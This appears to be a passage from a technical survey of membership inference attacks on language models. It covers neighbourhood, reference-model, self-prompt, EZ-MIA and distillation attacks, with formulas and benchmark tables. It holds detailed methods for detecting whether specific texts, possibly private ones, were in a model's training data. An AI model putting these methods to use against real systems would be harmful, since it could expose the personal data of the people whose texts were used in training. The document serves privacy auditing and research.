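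A language model that reads from left to right gives the same probabilities to every token before the changed word, so those terms cancel. If the change is at position $j$ and leaves the number of tokens $n$ the same, then

$$L(\tilde x)-L(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=j}^{n}\Big[\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})-\log p(\tilde x_i\mid \tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_{i-1})\Big]$$

Comparing a text with a neighbour therefore tests only the part from the changed word onwards, and dividing by the token count $n$ shrinks the effect in long texts. If a swap lowers the total log-probability by 3, it raises the loss of a 10-token tweet by 0.3 and that of a 200-token passage by 0.015, so one threshold is unlikely to suit both.

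### Why altered copies can replace a reference model

Calibration with a reference model compares the target model's loss on a text with the loss of another model that did not train on that text. The neighbourhood attack instead compares it with the target's own loss on similar texts that the target did not train on. Both losses then come from the same model, so differences between two models' skill in the subject do not affect the comparison.

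Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, put both methods into one formula. They considered an idealised model with unlimited capacity that fits its $N$ training texts perfectly, so that the probability $P_M(x)$ it gives to a text is the share of the training texts identical to $x$. If people write $x$ with probability $P_Q(x)$ and it occurs $k$ times in the training data, the best possible test of membership uses

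$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{P_M(x)}{P_Q(x)}=\frac{k}{N\,P_Q(x)}$$

This is the number of times the text occurs divided by the expected number. Nobody knows $P_Q$, so every attack needs a substitute. A reference-model attack uses the second model's probability for $x$, and the neighbourhood attack uses the target's average probability for the neighbours. But the idealised model would give zero probability to any neighbour outside its training data, which would make the neighbours useless for estimating $P_Q$. They help only because real models generalise and give sensible probabilities to sentences they were not trained on.

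Another explanation starts from the shape of the model's probabilities. Memorising a text raises its probability above that of the texts around it, so a member should sit on a small peak. In calculus one recognises a peak by a negative second derivative, and Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*, approximate it with pairs of altered texts, one step $h$ away from $x$ in opposite directions $z$ and $-z$:

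$$\frac{p(x+hz)+p(x-hz)-2p(x)}{h^2}$$

Changing a text in opposite directions removes the effect of any slope in the model's likelihood, since a rise on one side offsets a fall on the other. BERT's replacements don't come in opposite pairs, so part of what the neighbourhood attack measures may be slope. A sentence in its most usual wording is more likely than its neighbours whether or not the model trained on it. Fu and colleagues built approximate opposites by finding, for each replacement, a token about as far from the original in the other direction. In their full attack, which also uses a reference model, opposite pairs raised the average AUC slightly, from 0.918 with ordinary neighbours to 0.930 with pairs of words and 0.944 with opposite noise added to the embeddings.

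### When the neighbours mislead

Neighbours that are less natural than the original text make it look too easy. Duan and colleagues measured how much harder altered text is to predict, using copies of texts from Pythia's training data. They applied the LOSS attack at thresholds that flagged 10% of genuine non-members. When they replaced a single token with a random one, the attack flagged none of the altered copies. When they made copies as the neighbourhood attack does, but replaced 5% of the tokens with plausible alternatives, it flagged 2.5% of the copies of scientific papers and 2.3% of the copies of Wikipedia articles. If the copies were as natural as real text, it should have flagged at least 10%, especially as their originals were members. BERT-style replacements disrupt the text much less than random tokens do, but they still push the loss above that of ordinary unseen text.

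This excess varies between texts, so the attacker can't correct for it by moving the threshold. The licence notice from the earlier example is a non-member with a loss of 0.6. The target has memorised the wording and gives any other word a low probability, so the neighbours might have a loss of 1.0. The difference of −0.4 makes the notice look like a member. The comparable model in the earlier example also had a loss of 0.6 on the notice, so comparing the target with it avoided this mistake.

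The attack can make the opposite error on the weather bulletin and miss a member. Bulletins come from templates, so a neighbour that says "snow" instead of "rain" may also be in the training data, word for word. The neighbours then have losses as low as the original's, and the difference shrinks towards zero.

This can happen even if the neighbours are not in the data, since training on a text also teaches the model something about its near-copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment with ten copies of a planted sequence in the training data. When four tokens differed in each copy, the AUC for detecting the original fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. When 32 tokens differed, about a third of the sequence, it was still 0.68, compared with 0.59 after training on the original once. The experiment trained on altered copies and tested detection of the original,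 whereas a neighbourhood attack depends on how training on the original affects its copies, but there is no obvious reason for that effect to be absent.

Text written by a language model causes a different kind of false alarm. *DetectGPT* (2023) describes a way to detect such text, based on the finding that rewording a passage lowers its probability more if the model wrote it than if a person did. Koike and colleagues show that DetectGPT's formula is the same as the neighbourhood attack's. A text that has a much lower loss than its neighbours may therefore be one that the target trained on, or one that it would have been likely to write.

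Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, tested whether five other attacks mistake machine-written text for training data, using GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters. When they replaced the human-written Wikipedia non-members with continuations by Llama 3.1, the AUC of the LOSS attack fell from 0.66 to 0.20, because it ranked most of the machine-written passages as likelier members than the real members. They did not run the neighbourhood attack, but it is similar to DetectGPT, so there is little reason to expect it to do better. An article that a journalist drafts with a chatbot could therefore be misclassified as training data.

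### The test on a fine-tuned GPT-2

Mattern and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, in turn on 60,000 news summaries, 150,000 tweets and 100,000 excerpts from Wikipedia. These texts were the members, and equal numbers of other texts from the same collections were the non-members, so an attack has little to gain from differences in date or subject. On held-out text, fine-tuning lowered the model's perplexity from 56.8 to 30.0 for news and from 200.3 to 84.7 for tweets.

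They compared the neighbourhood attack with the LOSS attack and with attacks that use one reference model. They call the latter LiRA, although none of these attacks fits distributions to many models. The simplest reference was GPT-2 before fine-tuning, which needs no extra data. For news and for tweets, they also trained two references on similar but not identical text. The news references used articles from other categories and from another collection, and the tweet references used tweets gathered for research on mental health and on offensive language. The ideal reference was trained on a separate part of the target's collection, which a real attacker could hardly obtain. The table gives the AUC, followed by the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

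| Attack | News | Tweets | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOSS | 0.64; 3.50% | 0.60; 2.08% | 0.52; 1.06% |
| Neighbours | 0.79; 8.29% | 0.77; 7.35% | 0.62; 2.32% |
| Reference: GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 0.76; 4.24% | 0.75; 5.66% | 0.54; 1.21% |
| Reference: other news categories / mental-health tweets | 0.78; 4.91% | 0.81; 6.49% | – |
| Reference: other news collection / offensive tweets | 0.75; 4.76% | 0.77; 6.61% | – |
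| Reference: same distribution as the target | 0.94; 18.90% | 0.89; 13.90% | 0.90; 11.70% |

At an FPR of 1%, the neighbourhood attack caught more than twice the share of members that the LOSS attack did, without any extra training data. It still missed more than nine members in ten, and nearly all of them on Wikipedia. Mattern and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on news with DP-SGD, a training method that limits how much any one example can change the model. The attack's TPR at a 1% FPR fell from 8.29% to 1.52% under a fairly loose limit and to 1.29% under a tighter one. This is good evidence that the attack was detecting the influence of individual texts.

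The next table shows how the TPR at a 1% FPR depends on the number of neighbours and the number of words changed in each.

| Neighbours per text | Words changed | News | Tweets | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2.98% | 3.93% | 1.57% |
| 10 | 1 | 4.57% | 4.88% | 1.81% |
| 25 | 1 | 6.65% | 6.21% | 2.02% |
| 50 | 1 | 8.19% | 6.63% | 2.17% |
| 100 | 1 | 8.29% | 7.35% | 2.32% |
| 100 | 2 | 4.09% | 4.86% | 1.76% |
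| 100 | 3 | 4.18% | 4.37% | 1.44% |

On news text, the attack did worse than the LOSS attack when it used five neighbours. An average over five copies depends heavily on which words BERT changed, and that noise can outweigh the benefit of calibration. Fifty neighbours are enough for most of the gain.

Changing two words per neighbour instead of one roughly halved the TPR on news. Mattern and colleagues had thought that more changes might help, because a single changed word might barely move the loss. One possible explanation for the drop is that copies with two changes are less natural. Another is that the attack adds up the scores of the swaps in each neighbour and keeps the 100 neighbours with the highest totals, so the same few high-scoring swaps can recur in many of them. A hundred neighbours with two changes each may therefore contain far fewer distinct changes than a hundred with one.

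### How far the claims hold

Mattern and colleagues describe their attack as competitive with a reference model that has perfect knowledge of the training distribution. The true positive rates they report show that whether this holds depends on the false positive rate.

| FPR | News: neighbours / ideal reference | Tweets: neighbours / ideal reference | Wikipedia: neighbours / ideal reference |
|---|---|---|---|
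| 1% | 8.29% / 18.90% | 7.35% / 13.90% | 2.32% / 11.70% |
| 0.1% | 1.73% / 3.76% | 1.43% / 1.59% | 0.27% / 3.70% |
| 0.01% | 0.29% / 0.16% | 0.28% / 0.28% | 0.10% / 0.12% |

At an FPR of 1%, the ideal reference catches about twice as many members as the neighbourhood attack on news and tweets, and five times as many on Wikipedia. The neighbourhood attack does as well on all three collections only at 0.01%, where both attacks catch almost no members. The threshold at that rate also depends on very few texts. If the test used all 60,000 news non-members, only six were false positives, and a different handful could have changed the result. On news, the ideal reference caught 0.16% of members at that rate, the same as GPT-2 before fine-tuning. Random differences between two training runs may be limiting the single reference model here, a problem the neighbourhood attack avoids because it involves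 no second run.

They also claim that neighbours consistently outperform reference models under realistic assumptions. This is true of the TPR at 1% and 0.1% FPR, but not of the AUC. The reference model trained on mental-health tweets reached an AUC of 0.81, against 0.77 for neighbours, although it had seen only 20,000 tweets and the target had seen 150,000. On news, the best realistic reference model was only 0.01 behind neighbours in AUC.

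Their evidence that reference models are fragile is stronger. They trained references on the ideal data for different numbers of passes and ran the reference-based attack with each. The attack worked best when the reference's perplexity on unseen text matched the target's, and it overtook the neighbourhood attack only when the two perplexities were almost equal. The perplexities of GPT-2 suggest why. Fine-tuning on news lowered the average loss on unseen news by $\log(56.8/30.0)$, or about 0.64 per token, and none of that drop is due to membership. A uniform drop would not change the ranking of texts. But the loss falls further on texts full of the collection's typical phrases, and calibrating with a reference that predicts such texts less well than the target cannot separate this drop from memorisation.

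If anything, the comparison favours the reference models, because Mattern and colleagues kept the version of each one that worked best in the attack. A real attacker could not pick that version without knowing some of the members.

The attack does worse in later tests. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and three larger models, GPT-J, Falcon-7B and LLaMA-7B, for up to ten passes, stopping early to avoid overfitting. Their "base" reference is the target model before fine-tuning. The table again gives the AUC followed by the TPR at a 1% FPR, averaged over the four models.

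| Attack | Wikipedia | News | XSum (BBC articles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOSS | 0.597; 1.2% | 0.564; 1.2% | 0.591; 1.2% |
| Neighbours | 0.627; 3.5% | 0.603; 3.1% | 0.578; 2.7% |
| Base reference | 0.699; 11.4% | 0.648; 8.6% | 0.747; 11.4% |

The neighbourhood attack again identified more than twice as many members as the LOSS attack at a low FPR, but its AUC was only slightly higher, and on XSum it was lower. The two studies disagree more about the base reference, which did worse than neighbours on every collection in the first study but better on every collection in this one. Part of the reason may be that the larger models could already predict such text well before they were fine-tuned, which left less general improvement to be mistaken for memorisation. But the base reference also did better on GPT-2, with an AUC of 0.710 on Wikipedia against 0.647 for neighbours, so model size cannot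 be the whole explanation. Anyone who can query the model from which the target was fine-tuned should probably try it as a reference before making neighbours. No such earlier model exists when the attack targets pre-training data, and in that setting Duan and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.511 for neighbours on the largest Pythia model.

### Noise and scrambled words

Galli, Melis and Cucinotta (2024) report in *Noisy Neighbors* that they had difficulty reproducing some of Mattern and colleagues' results, possibly because of limitations in the method for finding synonyms. They instead create neighbours by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the text's embeddings. In $d$ dimensions, each noisy copy lies about $\sigma\sqrt d$ from the original, so all neighbours are about equally far away, whereas a BERT replacement may be a close synonym or a rather distant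 one.

Galli and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 60% of WikiText, took passages of 126 tokens from the remainder as non-members, and made ten noisy neighbours per text. The AUC was 0.727, compared with 0.753 for calibration with ten separately trained models, and the two attacks were also close at low FPRs. That baseline was probably weaker than it sounds, because each of the ten models trained on only a tenth of the target's fine-tuning data, which made them weaker models than the target, and one of the ten had trained on any given member. The attack also needs a well-chosen $\sigma$. Its AUC has a single clear peak as $\sigma$ varies, so the best value is quick to find, but only for someone who already has known members and non-members. Adding the noise also requires access to the embedding layer, which goes beyond grey-box access. Galli and colleagues therefore recommend the method to auditors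 who want to avoid the compute needed to train other models, and do not present it as a realistic outside attack.

Polarized augment calibration (PAC), from Ye, Hu and colleagues' *Data Contamination Calibration for Black-box LLMs* (2024), compares a text with scrambled copies of itself instead of natural-sounding neighbours. It makes each copy by repeatedly swapping two randomly chosen tokens until the number of swaps is 30% of the text's length. PAC also replaces the loss with a score called the polarized distance, which is the average log-probability of the 5% of tokens most likely under the model, minus the average for the 30% least likely. It then subtracts the average score of five scrambled copies from the text's score.

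In PAC's test on LLaMA-13B, scrambling beat every other way of making copies. Replacing it with BERT-style neighbours lowered PAC's AUC by 7.5% on Wikipedia text and by 12.7% on Stack Exchange posts. Using no copies lowered it by only 4.2% and 5.4%, so the more natural neighbours were worse than using no copies. This may be specific to the polarized distance, which a one-word change barely affects in a long text. Still, it suggests that copies can be useful even when they are less probable than the original, as long as the alteration affects members and non-members differently.

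The size of PAC's advantage is less certain. Its average AUC over the models tested was 0.657 on the Wikipedia set and 0.621 on the Stack Exchange set, while the best rival averaged 0.629 and 0.593. In both sets the members date from before 2017 and the non-members from 2023 or later, which can inflate any attack's AUC. *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members by date and vocabulary, and found that PAC averaged 0.66 on the OLMo 2 models and plain perplexity averaged 0.65.

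Ye and colleagues also found a way to run the attack on models that reveal probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. OpenAI's interface let users add a bias to any token's score. The smallest bias that brings a token into the visible list gives the gap between its log-probability and that of a token already there, and a binary search finds this bias in a few queries per token. Using this method, they classified 64% of 50 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as part of GPT-4's training data. Outsiders cannot check that figure, and the attack's AUC of about 0.65 on other text is weak support for it.

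*FiMMIA* (2025) applies the idea to models that take images, audio or video together with text. It leaves the image or recording unchanged and makes 24 altered copies of the text, six by each of four methods: refilling masked words, deleting tokens, duplicating tokens and swapping tokens. It then trains an attack model on the results instead of subtracting an average. The attack model can learn which kinds of alteration are informative, but the attacker first needs texts whose membership is known.

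### Neighbours in place of many trained models

All the attacks on text described above, except FiMMIA's, reduce the neighbours to an average. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, by Francesco Rita, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, also uses their spread. The starting point is the version of LiRA that trains only OUT models. It fits a normal distribution to the OUT models' scores on an example and checks how far above them the target's score lies. Rita and colleagues fit the distribution to the target's own scores on neighbours instead:

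$$z(x)=\frac{s(x)-\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}$$

Here $s$ is a score that rises with the target's confidence in the example's label, and $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that score over the neighbours. A high $z$ indicates a member. In the ferry example, the four neighbours' losses have a standard deviation of about 0.07 under both models. The sentence's loss is seven standard deviations below the neighbours' mean under the model that trained on it, and 1.4 below under the other model.

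Rita and colleagues tested image classifiers and made neighbours in two ways. They either searched the test set for the most similar images or used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to produce variations of the original. The generator's strength setting controls how far a variation may depart from the original. At a strength of 0.45, the neighbours of a member scored much as the member itself did, because they were too close to an image the classifier had memorised. At 0.75, their scores resembled those that OUT models gave to the original. Neighbours further away are no longer informative about the example. The best distance differs from one image to the next, and Rita and colleagues found no way to predict it.

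An auditor who controls training can ease the trade-off by saving an early version of the model, which has learned the task but has not yet memorised particular images. The attack scores the neighbours with this early version and the example with the final model. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% on CIFAR-10 for this form of the attack with generated neighbours. The baseline is another single-model method, an earlier one by Steinke and others that does not calibrate for each example.

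| Training of the classifier | Baseline | Neighbours, early version | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.4% | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| With RelaxLoss, a defence against these attacks | 1.1% | 21.5% | 69.2% |
| With DP-SGD | 0.7% | 2.5% | 12.2% |

These figures are so high partly because Rita and colleagues gave the 500 test images wrong labels before training. A classifier that has not trained on a mislabelled image will almost never choose the wrong label, while one that has memorised the image will, so the gap between members and non-members is as wide as possible. They also reported the best result over several generator settings and chose the early version that leaked most. Under the two defences, which shrink the gap, the attack using neighbours achieved a much smaller share of LiRA's performance.

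They left language models to future work, so what follows for text is partly conjecture. Dividing by the spread is easy to copy, and DetectGPT already does it. There it raised the AUC for recognising machine-written text by about 0.02, which suggests a modest gain for membership inference too. One reason to expect no more is that LiRA's spread measures how much the loss on one text varies between training runs, while the neighbours' spread measures how much the loss varies between similar texts under one model. A sentence with many good synonyms may have a small neighbour spread and still have a loss that varies a lot from run to run.

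The trade-off in distance should apply to text too, and the results with one, two and three changed words fit it. For a lightly fine-tuned GPT-2, changing more words seems to make the copies unnatural enough to harm the attack before the greater distance helps. More distant neighbours might work better against a model that had memorised its texts more thoroughly, because close ones would share more of the original's low loss. Searching a collection of unseen documents for similar passages would avoid unnatural wording, but two passages on the same subject can differ in difficulty much more than a text and a copy with one word changed.

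Early versions are available for some language models, including Pythia, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. In single-pass pre-training, a checkpoint saved before the model reached a text has not trained on that text. An auditor who knows the order of the data can then use the checkpoint's loss on the text as the measure of difficulty, without neighbours. However, the checkpoint predicts text less well than the finished model, and the GPT-2 experiments show that a reference model quickly becomes less useful when its perplexity differs from the target's.

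## Reference models obtained without the training data

The neighbourhood attack needs no matching data because it doesn't use a reference model. Other attacks still use one but are designed to make it easier to obtain. The most accessible source of training text for the reference model is the target itself, because a model fine-tuned on a private collection tends to generate text similar to that collection.

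### A reference trained on the target's own output

Fu and colleagues combined their opposite pairs of altered texts with a reference model of this kind, built by a technique they call self-prompt calibration. The attacker prompts the target with short pieces of text from a public dataset on the same subject as the target's fine-tuning data and collects the continuations. The attacker then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model, which is the target as it was before fine-tuning, on those continuations. This copy's score for a text is the estimate of the text's difficulty. For a target fine-tuned on BBC articles, the prompts came from CNN and Daily Mail articles. Besides grey-box access, the attacker must be able to fine-tune the base model, either by downloading it or through a provider's fine-tuning service.

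Training the reference on the target's output reduces the mismatch that weakened Mattern and colleagues' reference models. The reference picks up the collection's subjects and stock phrases, so its loss, like the target's, falls on all texts that share them. It learns little about any one member unless the target reproduces that member word for word. If that happens, the attack might miss the texts that the target has memorised best, because the reference would have learned them too.

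The next table compares this with a reference fine-tuned on the public dataset itself. Each cell gives the AUC, then the TPR at FPRs of 1% and 0.1%, averaged over Fu and colleagues' four models.

| Reference fine-tuned on | Wikipedia | News | XSum (BBC articles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text of the same kind | 0.744; 15.1%; 3.1% | 0.707; 10.9%; 1.9% | 0.797; 15.8%; 4.3% |
| The target's own output (full attack) | 0.938; 61.1%; 34.6% | 0.909; 38.7%; 21.2% | 0.924; 40.9%; 30.6% |

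The full attack also uses altered copies, so the table shows the combined effect of two changes. Fu and colleagues tested the changes separately on GPT-J and LLaMA. Over the three collections, the AUC averaged 0.648 with the altered copies alone, 0.893 with the self-prompted reference model alone, and 0.917 with both. Nearly all of the gain comes from the reference model, so an attacker with a limited number of queries can leave out the copies with little loss in AUC. Both target models had barely overfitted. LLaMA's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 7.00 for members and 7.43 for held-out passages, a difference in average loss of only 0.06 per token.

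The choice of prompts matters little. On LLaMA, prompts from unrelated text lowered the AUC by at most 3.6%, 1,000 queries did about as well as 10,000, and prompts of only eight tokens still gave an AUC of about 0.9. Long prompts from unrelated text did worse than short ones, presumably because the target's output then resembles the prompt more and reveals less of its training data.

The size of the advantage is less certain. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, ran the published code on their own target models. On Wikipedia text, the attack identified 5.4% of members at a 1% FPR with Llama-2, whereas Fu and colleagues had reported 64.2% with the original LLaMA. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned for up to ten passes and Ilić and colleagues for three, which probably explains much of the gap. Self-prompt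 calibration was still the strongest of the earlier attacks in the rerun, with an average AUC of 0.84.

### The base model as the reference

Ilić and colleagues propose a simpler reference, the unmodified base model. It was trained on the same data as the target, apart from the fine-tuning data, and needs no further training. This reference did poorly in Mattern and colleagues' tests and better in those of Fu and colleagues, where the attacks compared average losses over whole texts. Ilić and colleagues argue that averaging weakens the attack, because fine-tuning on a text changes the model's predictions mainly at the tokens the model gets wrong.

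Their argument is based on how training changes token probabilities. A language model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. If the model gives the correct token a probability $p$, a training step pushes that token's raw score up in proportion to $1-p$. The push is 0.05 at $p=0.95$ and 0.95 at $p=0.05$. Easy tokens therefore hardly change, whether or not the text is a member. At hard tokens, a member's correct token becomes more probable, often without becoming the model's first choice.

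The attack, called EZ-MIA (EZ for "error zone"), works in three steps. It computes the log-probability of each token under the target and under the base model. It keeps only the positions where the target's most probable token is not the actual one. Then it adds up the rises and the falls at those positions separately and divides one total by the other:

$$\text{EZ}(x)=\frac{\sum_{t\in\mathcal E}\max(\delta_t,0)}{\sum_{t\in\mathcal E}\max(-\delta_t,0)},\qquad \delta_t=\log p_{\text{target}}(x_t)-\log p_{\text{base}}(x_t)$$

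Here $\mathcal E$ is the set of positions that the target gets wrong, and each probability is conditional on the preceding tokens. In an invented example, the harmonium letter contains the words "the harmonium in Ebersau wheezes", and for simplicity each word is one token.

| Word | Probability under the base model | Under a target that trained on the letter | Under a target that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
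| the | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| harmonium | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| in | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Ebersau | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.0015 |
| wheezes | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.045 |

Both targets get the three rare words wrong. For the target that trained on the letter, the rises are 1.39 for "harmonium" and 0.92 for "Ebersau", and the fall is 0.51 for "wheezes", so the score, which is the total rise divided by the total fall, is about 4.5. For the other target, the rise is 0.18 and the falls add up to 0.39, so the score is about 0.46. Doubling every change would leave both scores the same. This matters because log-probabilities vary much more on texts full of rare words than on plain ones, and a raw difference would rank those texts by the size of the changes.

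Ilić and colleagues tested this on texts of 128 tokens, with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members from each collection. They fine-tuned all the weights of the smallest GPT-2. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, they used LoRA, which takes less compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The table gives the AUC and the TPR at a 1% FPR.

| Target and collection | Difference in average loss from the base model | Self-prompt calibration | EZ-MIA |
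|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 0.810; 5.2% | 0.899; 17.5% | 0.984; 66.3% |
| GPT-2, news | 0.773; 2.0% | 0.879; 18.1% | 0.950; 39.4% |
| GPT-2, XSum | 0.961; 14.7% | 0.927; 31.4% | 0.993; 82.6% |
| Llama-2, Wikipedia | 0.623; 2.5% | 0.780; 5.4% | 0.771; 9.4% |
| Llama-2, news | 0.844; 3.8% | 0.898; 15.8% | 0.961; 46.7% |
| Llama-2, XSum | 0.799; 5.5% | 0.756; 5.3% | 0.840; 17.6% |

The first and last columns use the same two models, so the improvement, which is largest at a low FPR, comes entirely from how the attack combines the token probabilities. The fine-tuning method matters even more than the attack. On XSum, EZ-MIA detected 99.0% of members when the developer trained all of Llama-2's weights and 17.6% when the developer used LoRA. With GPT-2, the share fell from 82.6% to 1.5%.

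The method handles differences in text difficulty fairly well. When Ilić and colleagues sorted the texts into four groups by the base model's perplexity, the AUC for each group was between 0.878 and 0.924. The errors came from short texts on which the base model happened to do badly. False positives averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members. A high AUC also did not guarantee that the attack would identify many members reliably. On Enron emails, the AUC ranged from 0.721 to 0.886 across four models, but the attack caught only 1.7% to 3.4% of members at a 1% FPR.

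### How good the reference has to be

Ilić and colleagues also swapped the reference model while keeping everything else the same. The target was the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL fine-tuned on XSum, with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members.

| Reference model | AUC of EZ-MIA |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL before fine-tuning | 0.895 |
| GPT-2 XL fine-tuned on the target's own output | 0.891 |
| GPT-2 XL fine-tuned on Wikipedia | 0.864 |
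| DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2 | 0.789 |
| GPT-2 XL with random weights | 0.591 |

A model with random weights gives every token a similar, tiny probability, so subtracting its log-probabilities changes almost nothing. This means 0.591 is probably close to what the target's own probabilities achieve at the hard tokens without calibration. The difference between 0.591 and 0.895 measures the value of a reference that can predict text.

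Ilić and colleagues attribute the fall of 0.106 with DistilGPT2 to its different architecture. But DistilGPT2 also has only 82 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the target, and predicts all text less well. The test cannot separate the effects of architecture and size, though the earlier evidence on mismatched perplexity suggests that size accounts for much of the fall. The Wikipedia result is more encouraging for an attacker who can get only a model related to the base model, since fine-tuning the reference on an unrelated collection lowered the result by only 0.031.

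The reference trained on the target's output did no better than the untouched base model, although Fu and colleagues had found it much better. The two results are compatible because Fu and colleagues compared average scores, which shift when fine-tuning makes a whole collection more predictable, so a reference with the same shift helps a lot. EZ-MIA uses only the hard tokens and the balance of rises and falls, which may already remove most of the shared shift. The test also covers only one model and one collection, XSum, which is where the base reference did best for Fu and colleagues too.

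### References for a distilled student

The base model fails as a reference when training does not act directly on the text being tested for membership. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studied one such case, on-policy distillation. A small student model writes its own answer to a question. A larger teacher model receives the question and a reference answer, and computes the probability of each possible next token at every point in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student never receives the reference answer, which may contain, for example, a clinician's confidential notes. A member is a question and reference answer that the developer used in this training.

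Training never directly lowers the student's loss on the reference answer, so the LOSS attack on that answer has almost no signal. Its AUC was 0.516 on a student that Lu and colleagues trained from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems. In their attack, the attacker instead gives the student the question and the reference answer, samples eight responses, and scores every token in them under the student and under several reference models. Averaging the differences in log-probability over the same responses gave an AUC of 0.513 when the base model was the only reference, and 0.853 when the reference was the average of eight models that had gone through the same distillation on other records.

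The difference between the student and the base model contains the effect of every training record. Distillation makes the student better at mathematics in general, so its responses to both members and non-members are more probable under the student than under the base model. EZ-MIA has the same problem here. Its AUC on the sampled responses was between 0.503 and 0.583 for all 15 targets, which covered mathematics, medical questions and programming.

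Lu and colleagues' own attack, Leaky, compares the target with the best of the reference models at each token. If $\ell_T$ is the token's log-probability under the target and $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_K$ are those under $K$ reference models, the gap is

$$d=\ell_T-\max_{k}\ell_k$$

and the score of a record is the average over tokens and responses of

$$\max(d,0)-0.04\,\max(-d,0)$$

The small weight on negative gaps corrects for chance. If $K$ is 8 and the target did not train on the record, the target is effectively a ninth reference model, and by chance it will have the highest log-probability at about one token in nine. Both these chance leads and the shortfalls at the other tokens are larger where the nine models disagree more. If the log-probabilities are normally distributed, the average lead is 0.041 times the average shortfall, so subtracting 4% of the shortfalls cancels it. The correction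 serves the same purpose as dividing by the spread between training runs. Over the 15 targets, the mean AUC was 0.875 with the correction and 0.843 without it. The best earlier attack reached 0.826 on the same responses with the same eight references.

More references helped on every target. The AUC with one reference ranged from 0.612 to 0.910, and using eight instead raised it by 0.15 on average. Four references gave more than half of that gain on 14 of the 15 targets, and eight did better than four on all 15. The results for students trained with LoRA, where the signal is weaker, show how much the number of references still matters beyond four. The table gives the AUC and the TPR at a 1% FPR for Qwen3-1.7B.

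| Subject | One reference | Four references | Eight references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.551; 3.9% | 0.587; 7.6% | 0.646; 9.8% |
| Medical questions | 0.697; 14.1% | 0.758; 22.9% | 0.787; 26.8% |
| Programming | 0.565; 4.1% | 0.629; 7.4% | 0.659; 14.6% |

In the main experiments, Lu and colleagues trained the reference models on records from the same dataset as the target, leaving out all the candidates. An outsider would seldom have such records, so they also tried two substitutes. One was a different public dataset. For the five mathematics targets, they trained the references on DeepMath-103K instead of the targets' source, OpenThoughts-Math. The mean AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.78, and the mean TPR at a 1% FPR from 45% to 20%. The attack still did much better than any that uses the base model.

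The other substitute was a set of synthetic records. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrote new problems and reference answers modelled on the candidate records, without knowing which of them were members. Reference models trained on these records supported effective attacks on mathematics and medical questions but worked less well on programming. Lu and colleagues suggest that it is harder to invent a programming task whose requirements and solution both resemble the original. Synthetic records that are too close to the candidates may also cause a problem. A reference model trained on a near-copy of a record has partly learned the record, as the earlier experiments on altered copies found, so its loss understates the difficulty.

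The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the base model, the teacher and the training settings. The records strongly influenced these students, which went through their training data four to eight times. However, the attacker does not need token probabilities. A version that checks only whether the target's first-choice token matches the sampled one had an AUC between 0.660 and 0.854, but it required several thousand queries per record.

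### Pre-trained models have no predecessor

Self-prompted references, base models and references trained on substitute records all depend on the target being a further-trained version of an earlier model. That model has already learned the language and most of the facts from the same pre-training data as the target. The two differ mainly in the added data, and the attacker only has to distinguish one added record from the rest.

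A pre-trained model started from random weights, so the only earlier model cannot predict text, and the AUC of 0.591 above shows how little such a reference helps. Self-prompting does not solve the problem either, because a few thousand samples can represent a small private collection but cannot train a model from scratch. Training a comparable model on generated text would take billions or trillions of tokens. Another developer's pre-trained model is free and competent, but it has probably trained on many of the same web pages, perhaps including the one in question, and nobody outside the company can check.

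The signal also shrinks as the training set grows. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000, 50,000 and 250,000 Wikipedia passages, and the AUC of EZ-MIA fell from 0.870 to 0.797 to 0.724. The largest set contains about 32 million tokens, so a trillion-token corpus is about 30,000 times larger. The number of passes seems to matter less when the training set is small. On GPT-2 XL, EZ-MIA identified 54.1% of members at a 1% FPR after one pass over XSum, compared with 90.2% after three. Ilić and colleagues describe pre-training data as an open challenge for their method.

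Zhang et al. (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, use a later version of the target model as the reference when no earlier version is available. They fine-tune the target on a small amount of text that it has certainly not trained on, from the same field as the candidates, and measure how much each candidate's score changes. In their experiments, the scores of non-members changed more than those of members, and using this difference raised the AUC of existing attacks on common benchmarks.

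The procedure resembles Watson and colleagues' calibration via forgetting, but there the extra training should change the members' scores. Zhang et al. rely on the model learning from the new text in a way that carries over to non-members, while its predictions on members have little room to improve. Both effects are plausible, and which one is larger should depend on how long the extra training lasts and how closely the new text resembles the non-members. That resemblance is also a weakness, because if the new text and the non-members both date from after the target's training ended, the extra training may only teach the model about recent events. The attack would then detect the date of a text rather than whether it was a member.

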